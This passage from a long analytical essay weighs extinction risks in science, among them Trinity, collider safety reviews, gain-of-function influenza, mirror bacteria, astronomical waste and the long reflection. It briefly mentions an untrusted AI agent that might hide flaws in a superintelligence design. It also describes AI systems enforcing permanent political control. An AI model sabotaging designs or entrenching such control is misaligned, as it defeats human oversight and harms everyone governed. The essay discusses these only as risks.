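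The table omits good-enough targets because they offer little protection for any of these goals. It omits superintelligence because limits on the searcher don't carry over to the result. A machine working under a strict deadline could still design a successor with no limits, and if its task is to build a superintelligence, a powerful maximiser may be what it was asked to build. Bengio and colleagues would use a Scientist AI to investigate whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, rather than rely on an untrusted agent that might put hidden flaws into the design. This addresses the danger a superintelligence would pose once built, provided that people wait for the answer before building one.

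In a search for a theorem, operators can seal off the computer, cap its time and accept only a formal proof, all with little loss. A search for an ageing treatment can't be limited this way, but human control may slow it less than it seems, because much of the waiting is for cells and patients. If a trial takes three years and human review adds a month, the search slows by about 3%, far below the race model's 40% limit. Review slows early laboratory work more. If an experiment takes a day and its review takes another, the pace halves, which exceeds that limit for a searcher with a hazard of 0.2% a year.

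## How have scientists weighed research that might kill everyone?

Several limits on a searcher depend on people judging whether an experiment is safe, and scientists have already had to make that judgment about research that might kill everyone. Physicists asked colleagues to calculate the danger and went ahead when it looked small enough, without agreeing beforehand how small it had to be. Biologists have been quicker to call for a halt, in one case years before anyone could have taken the dangerous step.

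### Could an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The bomb would release energy by splitting heavy nuclei, but Teller worried that its heat might also make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion, in which light nuclei join at very high temperatures, releases energy too, so the reaction might spread until the whole atmosphere had burned. The hydrogen in seawater was another possible fuel.

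J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to consult Arthur Compton, the head of the bomb project's Chicago laboratory. Wiescher and Langanke report in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024) that the two men thought they needed more experiments to confirm that the air wouldn't burn. But they feared Germany would build a bomb first. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they decided to press ahead while trying to work out the risk.

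Hans Bethe, who later led the theorists at Los Alamos, soon calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely, and Emil Konopinski studied it in more detail. In 1946 Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a classified report. The reaction can spread only if newly heated air gains energy faster than it loses it. Hot electrons give off X-rays, which carry energy away because the air is transparent to them. The three men compared the gains and losses over a range of temperatures, making the more dangerous assumption when they were unsure, and found that the losses were always larger.

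The first bomb test, called Trinity, had already taken place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, before anybody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured this in the 1950s and, as Wiescher and Langanke explain, found fusion even less likely than the report had assumed. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and seawater with about twenty times its actual amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

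So the theorists were right, but they had less evidence in 1945 than later. That October, Teller told a colleague that the risk had been greater at the first test, because their conclusions then relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was defending the safety of the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to exaggerate the contrast. Bethe, however, said in an interview Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that he had been completely certain, and had worried only that a part he helped design would fail.

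General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, set the date of the test. Carr (2021) explains in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* that President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam and needed to know whether the bomb worked. When a storm threatened to bring radioactive fallout down on nearby residents, the leaders delayed the test by ninety minutes but wouldn't move it to another day. By then, the possibility that the test would burn the atmosphere had become a joke, and the physicist Enrico Fermi was taking bets on it.

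#### Compton's three in a million

A famous number from this episode comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account of a conversation with Compton, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. She reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

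No known calculation gives that figure. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) found nothing in the 1946 report that anyone could use to derive a probability. Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary, and Bethe said it was far too large and suggested that Compton had made it up. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations.

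The figure may still be the risk that Compton thought acceptable. Kent infers that Compton probably did say it, since he never corrected Buck in print, but Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood him. Compton died three years after the article appeared, so his silence is fairly weak evidence. If he did accept such a risk, it was considerable. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to roughly 7,000 *expected deaths* (the chance of the catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill).

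### Colliders and the end of the Earth

The next fear concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island, which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Critics worried that it might make a *strangelet*, a small lump of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth.

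A strangelet disaster would require several doubtful assumptions to all be true. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson on what they were. Strangelets would have to exist, form stable lumps, and carry a negative charge, although theory strongly favours a positive one. The collider would also have to be able to produce them.

Before RHIC began operating in 2000, two groups of physicists reviewed the danger. Busza and colleagues reported to the laboratory that ran the collider, and Dar and colleagues worked at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Both groups gave theoretical reasons for thinking strangelets harmless, and both also relied on natural experiments. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it.

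The comparison is inexact because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would fly off at high speed and might pass through the Moon without reacting, while one made in a head-on collision at RHIC could be slow enough to stay on Earth. Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strangelets from those collisions would eventually slow down and end up inside new stars, and if they were dangerous, astronomers would see more stars explode than they do.

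These arguments put an upper bound on the risk. The true risk could be zero, and Kent accepts that it is zero if current theory is correct. But some commentators, including both groups at first, said the bounds were reassuring even without the theory. Kent tested this claim by asking whether anyone would run the collider if the risk were as high as the bound allowed. With six billion people alive, the bounds for ten years of operation imply the following expected deaths.

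| Basis of the bound | Chance of catastrophe, at most | Expected deaths, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Rate of exploding stars, main bound | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Survival of the Moon, middle assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Survival of the Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Kent argued that a risk at the main bound was unacceptable, because no government would have approved a collider certain to kill 120 people. The first version of the Busza review had said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised such remarks, Busza and his colleagues withdrew them and said that they weren't trying to decide what risk was acceptable. But the US government had already approved the collider, partly because of the first version, as Kent understood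 it, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) adds that the news media lost interest after the reassuring reviews and paid no attention when the errors came to light.

Kent also asked how small the risk would have to be to meet other safety standards. British guidelines for nuclear waste aimed to keep the yearly chance of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. Killing six billion people is about a billion times worse, so the same standard would allow a yearly risk of at most about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>. Counting future generations would make the limit far stricter.

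One objection is that this ignores the benefits of the research. Kent partly agrees, but replies that benefits can only justify a risk, not make it negligible. He adds that nobody had defended RHIC by saying that its discoveries were worth some chance of destroying the Earth. Others propose comparing the collider with asteroids, which might have about a one in a billion chance of causing human extinction each year. He answers that a natural danger doesn't entitle anybody to add an avoidable one, just as the fact that everyone dies eventually wouldn't excuse a factory that killed 10,000 people a year.

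A limit of 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> may be too strict to use, since hardly any argument about new physics can justify that much confidence. Kent's criticism of the procedure is harder to answer. The scientists who judged whether the risk was acceptable were mostly physicists chosen by the laboratories, and they had no agreed standard to apply. He wanted the limit set well before the experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate.

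#### Black holes at CERN

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up in 2008, raised the fear that a tiny black hole might swallow the Earth. A safety study by Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments, each of which would still apply if the one before it failed. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have left some trapped inside the Earth, and we would have noticed. If they were stable and uncharged, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

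The study concluded that there was no significant risk but gave no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have never published a probability for this danger, although Mangano mentioned one in a talk at Oxford. The chance he mentioned was below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>, which is so small that it is hard to accept without question.

### What if the calculation is wrong?

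Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its argument is flawed. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10 million, to the risk. That is a hundred times the report's own figure, so almost all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. Checking the calculation for errors could therefore change the total much more than making it more precise would.

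A 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. The Dar analysis of strangelets needed about thirty steps, and with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. Experts make mistakes even when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers had left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

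The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. In the example, lowering it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million would reduce the total risk to 1.1 in a billion, almost the figure in the report. A mistake in a safety argument doesn't make the experiment dangerous, because the strangelet would still need all its unlikely properties. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. Many physicists would probably assume it readily, but neither side has much evidence for a particular number.

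Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reason that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. They also admit that their own argument might be wrong. Even a reader who gives it only a 10% chance of being right should still move their estimate far from the report's figure.

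Having several independent arguments for safety helps more than having a lower risk estimate from one argument. If two safety arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The black-hole study is strong because it uses more than one argument, although its arguments share some physics and so aren't fully independent. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent recommended giving somebody the job of looking for flaws, because even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming when the Earth is at stake.

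### Doesn't our survival show that they were right?

Neither Trinity nor the colliders destroyed the world. If 1,000 planets each ran an experiment with a 50% chance of destroying the planet, about 500 would survive, and the scientists on every surviving planet could point to a perfect safety record. They would have the same record if the experiment had been harmless, so they couldn't tell from the record alone which kind of experiment they had run.

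Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found this mistake in the collider reviews in 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years. Observers always find that their own planet has survived so far, however often other planets are destroyed. They got around this by considering when the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, most observers would live early in the history of the universe, before disaster reached them. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that these disasters are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from colliders below 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> a year, lower than the main bound from Dar and colleagues. Finding the flaw revealed no danger, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

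Surviving an experiment does rule out a danger that would occur every time it is run. If the air could burn at the temperature of the Trinity explosion, it would have burned, so a second identical bomb carries no further risk of igniting it. But surviving the first test doesn't show that it was a reasonable gamble or rule out a danger that strikes only occasionally, and it gives less reassurance about a much larger bomb.

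Colliders could pose a repeated danger, because each collision would have a separate chance of making a strangelet. Dar and colleagues claimed that their bound on the risk made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that the bound doesn't show this. At the highest rate it allows, 2 in a billion a year, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point in 500 million years is about 63%.

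Better evidence comes from events that people could have survived and observed, such as the destruction of distant stars or a laboratory accident that infects one person. Influenza researchers have records of such accidents.

### Making influenza spread more easily

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each altered an H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. They wanted to learn which mutations would make bird flu dangerous, so that health authorities could watch for them and prevent a pandemic. Critics feared that an infected laboratory worker would start a pandemic.

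In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby (2014) estimated the chance that a laboratory accident would start a pandemic. US records suggested that a high-containment laboratory has about a 0.2% chance each year of accidentally infecting a worker. Simulations of influenza gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infection would spread widely. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year.

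The total risk depends on how much work laboratories do. Over 100 laboratory-years, such as ten laboratories working for ten years, the chance of at least one pandemic is 1 − 0.9999<sup>100</sup>, or about 1%, at the lower rate and 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 9.5%, at the higher one. A committee that approves each project because that project's risk is only 0.1% could therefore approve a programme with nearly a one in ten chance of causing a pandemic. A first year without a pandemic does not make the second year safer, because somebody could make a mistake in any year.

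Fouchier (2015) replied, in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*, that average accident rates don't apply to a laboratory with precautions like his. He calculated that his work would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, or about 3 in 100 billion a year. Such precautions are a good reason to expect fewer accidents than average, but when the calculated risk is that low, the chance that the argument behind it is wrong matters far more. If there is a 1% chance that Fouchier's argument fails and the lower rate from Lipsitch and Inglesby applies instead, the risk is about 1 in a million a year, which is roughly 30,000 times his figure but a hundredth of theirs.

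An influenza pandemic would very probably leave most people alive, so this case is less extreme than the others, but the expected deaths could still be higher. If a pandemic killed a million people, the lower rate would give 100 expected deaths per laboratory-year, nearly as many as the main strangelet bound allowed for ten years of RHIC.

Governments have intervened more in gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread, than they did with the colliders. The United States stopped funding some of these experiments in October 2014 and lifted the pause in December 2017, replacing it with a review of individual projects. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a stricter policy was ready. The order allowed 120 days to write the policy, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without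 one. A funding halt doesn't stop privately funded research or laboratories abroad.

### Stopping before the danger exists

Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A *mirror bacterium* would have these reversed. Nobody has made one, but some biologists had been working towards making one, partly to learn how life works.

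In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*. Immune systems recognise many bacteria by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium, which would be built from mirror images of the usual molecules. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. It could feed on nutrients that have no handedness and might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody create one unless compelling evidence showed it would be safe, and that funders not support the attempt. Adamala had worked on mirror cells herself and gave up the goal of creating one.

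This reverses the procedure at Trinity, where development continued while the theorists calculated. Almost all the danger in this search comes from reaching its goal, so researchers could stop well short of it. They didn't calculate a probability, and their case rests on what biologists know about ordinary bacteria, since there is no mirror bacterium to test. Their argument could be wrong, and under the formula from Ord and colleagues, doubts about an argument for *high* risk lower the estimate instead of raising it. But if the argument gives a 10% chance of catastrophe after the release of a mirror bacterium, and has a 90% chance of being completely mistaken, the remaining risk is still 1%, which is far higher than the risks at issue in the collider debate.

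At conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, much of the debate was about where research should stop. Mirror molecules are not alive, and some could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror version of the ribosome, which assembles proteins, would make such molecules easier to produce but would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. Banning only the final step, making the cell itself, would preserve most of the useful research but leave that step easier for a single reckless group to take.

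Giving up mirror bacteria meant losing comparatively little, because chemists can make most of the useful molecules without a living cell. Nobody has found a comparable substitute for a treatment for ageing.

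## What is the result worth, and what is lost if it comes later?

How much is lost through a delay depends on why people want the result. People want some knowledge for its own sake, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a ten-year delay would leave mathematicians' curiosity unsatisfied for ten more years. A ten-year delay to a treatment for ageing could mean hundreds of millions of deaths that the treatment would have prevented. Other knowledge would make catastrophe less likely, such as a reliable way to stop engineered pandemics, and a ten-year delay would expose humanity to ten more years of a risk it could have removed.

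Extinction is worse than a delay in all these cases, since nobody would be left to use the result or enjoy anything else. It is vastly worse than a late proof, but not always vastly worse than a late treatment. A risk that would be absurd to take for the proof might therefore be reasonable for the treatment, depending on whose lives count.

### What a discovery adds

In chapter 15 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a discovery as making information available earlier than it otherwise would be. If somebody else would have proved a theorem six months later, the value of the first proof was in having the theorem six months earlier, however brilliant the proof was. The chapter opens with a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner could have done something important and didn't. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*,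 expected the joke to anger many fellow mathematicians but thought the argument behind it was wise.

Bostrom allows that having a solution slightly sooner can be immensely valuable. This is most plausible when people use it at once, either for a practical purpose or as the basis for other important and urgent work. Questions about the fundamental nature of reality are worth answering, but they are rarely urgent. He suggests leaving some of them for better minds to answer later, whether superintelligent machines or people with enhanced abilities. Meanwhile, today's thinkers could work to make such minds more likely to exist. He wants some of the best minds to consider moving to problems where timing matters, but he doesn't want everybody to give up pure mathematics or philosophy.

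Machines are already better than people at some mathematics. Someone who had disproved the unit distance conjecture in 2014, when the book came out, would have brought the result forward by only twelve years. Philosophy has no proof checker, so it will be harder to tell when a machine's philosophical answers are better than ours.

A reader of Haggstrom's post objected that nobody can tell in advance when a result will be needed. His example was the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a roughly century-old piece of algebra that Google's search engine relied on at the start. If mathematicians had found it fifty years later, Google would have lost nothing, but a delay of two hundred years would have mattered. Haggstrom replied that people have to choose research priorities even when they are very unsure. The example fits Bostrom's measure, because it shows that getting a result fifty years earlier can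 be worth nothing for a particular use, but it also shows that the measure is hard to apply in advance.

Haggstrom also considered two groups that announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day. Suppose that without them the proof would have taken another ten years. Neither paper alone brought the result forward, because the other would have appeared anyway, yet together they brought it forward by ten years. He found this strange, but it makes sense as advice about what to stop, because closing one of two such laboratories would not delay the result, while closing both would delay it by ten years.

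The best objection he could think of was that the value of mathematics lies in ordinary people working it out, so a machine's proof would be worth much less. He rejected this as arbitrary. So few people can enjoy a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he argued, that funding mathematics for this reason comes close to asking taxpayers to pay for mathematicians' pleasure. But the objection has since become stronger, because mathematicians have found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof so hard to learn from. If a machine solves a problem, we may get the answer decades sooner but understand it only a little sooner than we would have otherwise.

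### How much risk is a century worth?

Suppose a dangerous search would produce a theorem today, and a safe one would produce the same theorem in a hundred years, after which people would use it for a million years. The dangerous search would add 100 years of use, or about 0.01%. If it destroys humanity, all of the use is lost. An added extinction risk above about 1 in 10,000 therefore outweighs the gain.

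In general, if people would otherwise use a result for *N* years, having it *d* years sooner justifies an added risk of at most

*r* = *d* / (*N* + *d*).

| Years of use after the safe search | Most risk worth taking for 1 year sooner | For 100 years sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |

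In the race model's first example, the search itself had a little over a 5% chance of destroying humanity. That is more than 500 times the highest risk worth taking to get the result a century sooner, if humanity would use it for a million years.

This calculation assumes that the theorem is equally useful every year and that its benefits count equally whenever they come and whoever receives them. It leaves out everything else that extinction would end. If the theorem makes each year of human life only 1% better, counting those other losses lowers the limit from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in a million. The calculation also treats humanity's end as a fixed date. Ord shows in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024) that speeding up general progress is no gain if it brings that end forward by the same amount.

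The million years is the most important assumption, because it requires humanity to become far safer than it is now. Ord guessed that the risk for this century is 1 in 6. If that risk recurred every century, a hundred-year wait for the theorem would carry the same chance that nobody was left to use it. The limit would then be 1 in 6 instead of 1 in 10,000, again counting only the use of the theorem. Caring less about later years also raises the limit. Someone who counts each year 1% less than the one before would accept a risk of up to about 63%. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous a search is and how useful its result will be, but disagree about whether to hurry, because only one of them expects a long future and counts all of it.

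### When the result prevents catastrophes

The length of the future matters much less if the result itself prevents catastrophes. For example, a defence against engineered pandemics could remove an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year. Having it ten years sooner would avoid a 1% chance of extinction, which would justify an added extinction risk from the search of up to about 1%. Having it a century sooner would justify up to about 9.5%. These limits are the same whether the future would have lasted a thousand years or a billion, because extinction would be equally bad whether the search or a pandemic caused it. People who disagree about how much future generations matter can therefore use the same limits.

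*Superintelligence 29*, in its summary of Bostrom's chapter, separates timeless problems, which he advises postponing, from time-sensitive ones such as AI safety. A method for controlling a very capable AI system has a deadline, which hardly any theorem does. The method is worth most if it exists before anybody switches such a system on, and a year later it might be worth nothing.

Researchers have to estimate the hazard that their work would remove, and they have an interest in estimating it to be large. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate was that a year of the bird flu experiments in one laboratory carried a 0.01% chance of starting a pandemic. To avoid increasing the overall risk, that year's work had to remove at least a 0.01% chance of an equally bad pandemic from some other source. It is hard to check whether it did, because nobody can observe a pandemic that didn't happen.

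### Astronomical waste

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives by far the largest estimate of what is lost through delay. Every year that humanity stays on Earth, stars burn energy that could have supported people. Bostrom put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own, at about 10<sup>13</sup>. With advanced technology, computers built around a star might perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, and simulating a human mind might take 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Computers around all the stars could then run about 10<sup>38</sup> minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses about 10<sup>38</sup> lives, or about 10<sup>29</sup> every second.

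The estimate assumes that simulated people would have lives like ours, but the argument doesn't depend on this. With only ten billion biological humans around each star, every second of delay would still lose more than ten trillion possible lives.

Despite these losses, Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our actions might change when we settle them by only years or decades. If the future could last a billion years, 1% of it is ten million years, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. The number of lives lost per second doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies the losses from delay and from catastrophe equally.

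He added that even the slightest effect on the probability of success would outweigh any effect on timing. His figures don't support a claim that strong. With a billion years at stake, a precaution that takes a century has to lower the risk by at least 1 in 10 million to be worth the wait. This overstatement matters little in practice, because nobody can estimate existential risk that precisely.

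If humans went extinct, another civilisation might still use the stars. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, where he works, the philosopher William MacAskill considers what would happen if humans died out and most other mammals survived. He thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of space at around 50%. If these replacements were as good as we are, preventing human extinction might be worth about 75% less than it first appeared. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of 2.5 million years instead of ten million. Both figures are so much longer than fifty years that the correction makes no difference to a decision about waiting that long.

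In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) question whether reducing existential risk should be the overwhelming priority. They argue that this priority assumes nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible. But humanity could survive with values, institutions or a distribution of power that keep it from achieving much of what it could. In that case, waiting could be worthwhile even if it didn't reduce the chance of extinction, as long as people used the time to make better choices.

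### Whose lives count?

On the *impersonal view*, the lives of possible future people count as well as those of people alive today. On the *person-affecting view*, a choice is good or bad because of what it does to people who exist now. Someone who holds this view can still think extinction terrible, because it would kill everybody alive, but they don't count the people who would never be born as a further loss.

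Bostrom explains why one might ignore people who will certainly be born later, odd as that may seem. Any choice with large effects on the future also changes who those people will be. If a new technology arrives a year later, couples meet and conceive at different moments, and different children are born. The delay hasn't made those children worse off, since without it they wouldn't have existed.

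The two views can lead to opposite conclusions about whether to hurry a treatment for ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, a figure Bostrom uses in his 2026 paper on superintelligence. Suppose the treatment would prevent half of those deaths, and hurrying would deliver it ten years sooner but add a 1% risk of extinction. Hurrying would save about 310 million people, while a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. On the person-affecting view, hurrying is better because the lives saved are nearly four times the expected deaths.

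Suppose that, without a catastrophe, 100 million people would be born every year for a million years, or 100 trillion people in total. A 1% chance of losing those lives is an expected loss of a trillion. On the impersonal view, the expected gain from waiting is therefore more than 3,000 times the loss.

Most intermediate positions favour waiting. In this example, the two options break even if a future life counts for about 1/4,300 of a present one. Few people who care about their descendants at all would set the weight lower than that. A strict defender of the person-affecting view would answer that the right weight is zero, because nobody suffers from not being born. The assumption of a million-year future is also open to the same doubt as before. If the future lasted only 200 years, even someone who counted future lives fully would narrowly favour hurrying.

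The views don't conflict in this way over a theorem. Proving the Riemann hypothesis ten years sooner wouldn't save anybody, so on either view it would be terrible to accept a 1% chance of killing eight billion people for it. The views also tend to agree about defences against extinction, since these would benefit both living people and future generations. They disagree most about results that could save people who are alive now but would otherwise die during the wait.

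Bostrom argued that, on the person-affecting view, the importance of preventing extinction depends on how long people alive today could live. If none of them will live to see the settlement of space, each would lose about 40 years of life on average in a sudden extinction. He considered this loss similar in scale to those from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but wouldn't outweigh everything else. But he thought it would be overconfident to put the chance that some people alive today will live enormously long lives below 1%. If they might, avoiding catastrophe becomes much more important to them, and so does speed, because they have to stay alive until the technology arrives. He later modelled this trade-off between safety and speed, and in the simplest of his models people alive today gain from launching superintelligence even if the chance that it kills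 everyone is just under 97%.

### The long reflection

Working out what humanity ought to value may be the longest search of all. Ord and MacAskill promote one way to do it, called the *long reflection*. Humanity would first reduce existential risk to a very low level and keep it there. It would then take as long as it needed to work out what to aim for, before taking any steps it couldn't undo. Ord's examples of such steps include settling other stars and genetically changing human biology.

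The economist Robin Hanson quotes several proposed lengths for the long reflection, from centuries to perhaps a million years, in his 2021 Overcoming Bias post *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*. MacAskill once imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and called that "absolutely nothing" compared with the billions of years that might follow.

On the impersonal view, he is right that the delay itself loses little. Ten thousand years is 0.001% of a billion, so the reflection would be worthwhile if it improved the future by more than that. The improvement might be large. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026) reports MacAskill's argument that the best possible future is probably a very narrow target. If so, a civilisation that spread through space with slightly wrong values could miss most of what was possible. On the person-affecting view, however, everyone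 now alive would die before the answer arrived, unless somebody cured ageing first.

The civilisation conducting this search has to survive until it finishes. To have a 99% chance of lasting 10,000 years, it would need an annual hazard of about 1 in a million, roughly 1,800 times lower than the rate Ord's guess implies for this century. If the reflection lasted a million years, natural risks alone could end it. At the upper bound of 1 in 870,000 a year for natural extinction, only about a third of such civilisations would survive. The true natural rate may be much lower, but the first stage of the plan is still an enormous undertaking.

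#### Could it ever end?

Hanson objects that preventing irreversible change would take far more control than preventing extinction. Ord hopes that a few binding international rules would be enough to stop one or two countries from endangering everybody. But people's everyday choices about work, families and technology tend to move in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require a world government with much more intrusive powers than one that only prevented nuclear war.

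He also fears that the reflection would never end. People who grew up in a static world devoted to discussing values might come to see it as ideal. If leaving it required a strong consensus, a small group could block the decision for ever. For instance, if 100 groups each had a veto and an independent 5% chance of preferring to stay, the chance that no group vetoed leaving would be only 0.6%.

The danger of getting stuck matters much more than the 10,000-year delay. If reflection would double the value of the future, it is worth trying as long as the chance of getting stuck is below 50%, but if it would improve the future by only 1%, that chance has to be below about 1%. These limits assume that a permanently static world is worth nothing by comparison, which undervalues a world of peaceful debate, but they show that a small improvement could easily fail to justify the attempt.

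Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that philosophers could solve moral questions in isolation. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* raises a similar worry. Groups that misunderstood the world have suffered for it in war, trade and the search for food, and a safe world without growth would remove much of that pressure. Ideas might then spread because they were enjoyable or because they made their critics look wicked. Without growth, people could gain mainly by taking from one another, and they would use moral arguments to do so. People could therefore become worse at thinking even though they had more time for it. The essay recommends reflecting while the economy grows and humanity spreads through space, rather than beforehand.

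That criticism is aimed at a strict version of the plan. The essay acknowledges that MacAskill doesn't clearly rule out economic growth, and he wants different societies to try different ways of living, with fairly free migration between them. Migration would provide some evidence about which societies people prefer. But he would also stop any one country from becoming powerful enough to conquer the rest, possibly by limiting its population, which could keep people out of the places they most want to join. A reader of the essay adds that people often form their strongest moral commitments in response to urgent suffering, so a world without any might lead them to different values, which may or may not be better.

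#### The tools that would keep it stable

AI could make permanent control much easier than it has ever been. MacAskill's 2025 essay for Forethought describes how a dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely. It would train an AI system to enforce the constitution, give it control over the police and the army, and store copies of it in several places. The original system could check that newer systems still interpreted the rules the same way. People might use such a system to keep the peace during a long reflection, but a dictator could also use it to stay in power.

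A treatment for ageing would add to this danger, even though it would save lives. Death has always limited how long a ruler and a ruler's values could last. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AI system to imitate it, and then filling the government and the army with copies. Even a treatment that only stopped ageing would let the people then in power keep their positions for centuries.

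The same essay also includes a reply to Hanson, who treats open-ended change as the normal state of the world and a long reflection as an exception. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops. He expects that much of the change could end once people can live indefinitely, design their successors and run institutions with AI, whether or not anybody has reflected first. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be. If he is right, refusing a long reflection doesn't guarantee an open future, and the values that last could be those of whoever gains control first. His estimate is a personal judgement, though, and a bad reflection could be the event that fixes which values last.

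Other defenders say that Hanson wants different things. A reply in *Robin Hanson on the long reflection* points out that the whole purpose of the plan is to make the distant future good by present human values, which he isn't trying to do. This may explain why giving up the plan's benefits doesn't bother him, but somebody who shares its aims should still worry about vetoes and world government.

MacAskill has since proposed a broader idea in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is any intermediate state of society that is on course for a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but gets a good education to keep options open. A viatopia might have material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, ways for better arguments to win over time, and many possible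 futures still available. The long reflection is one possible form of viatopia, so a viatopia doesn't require everyone to stop and debate for 10,000 years.

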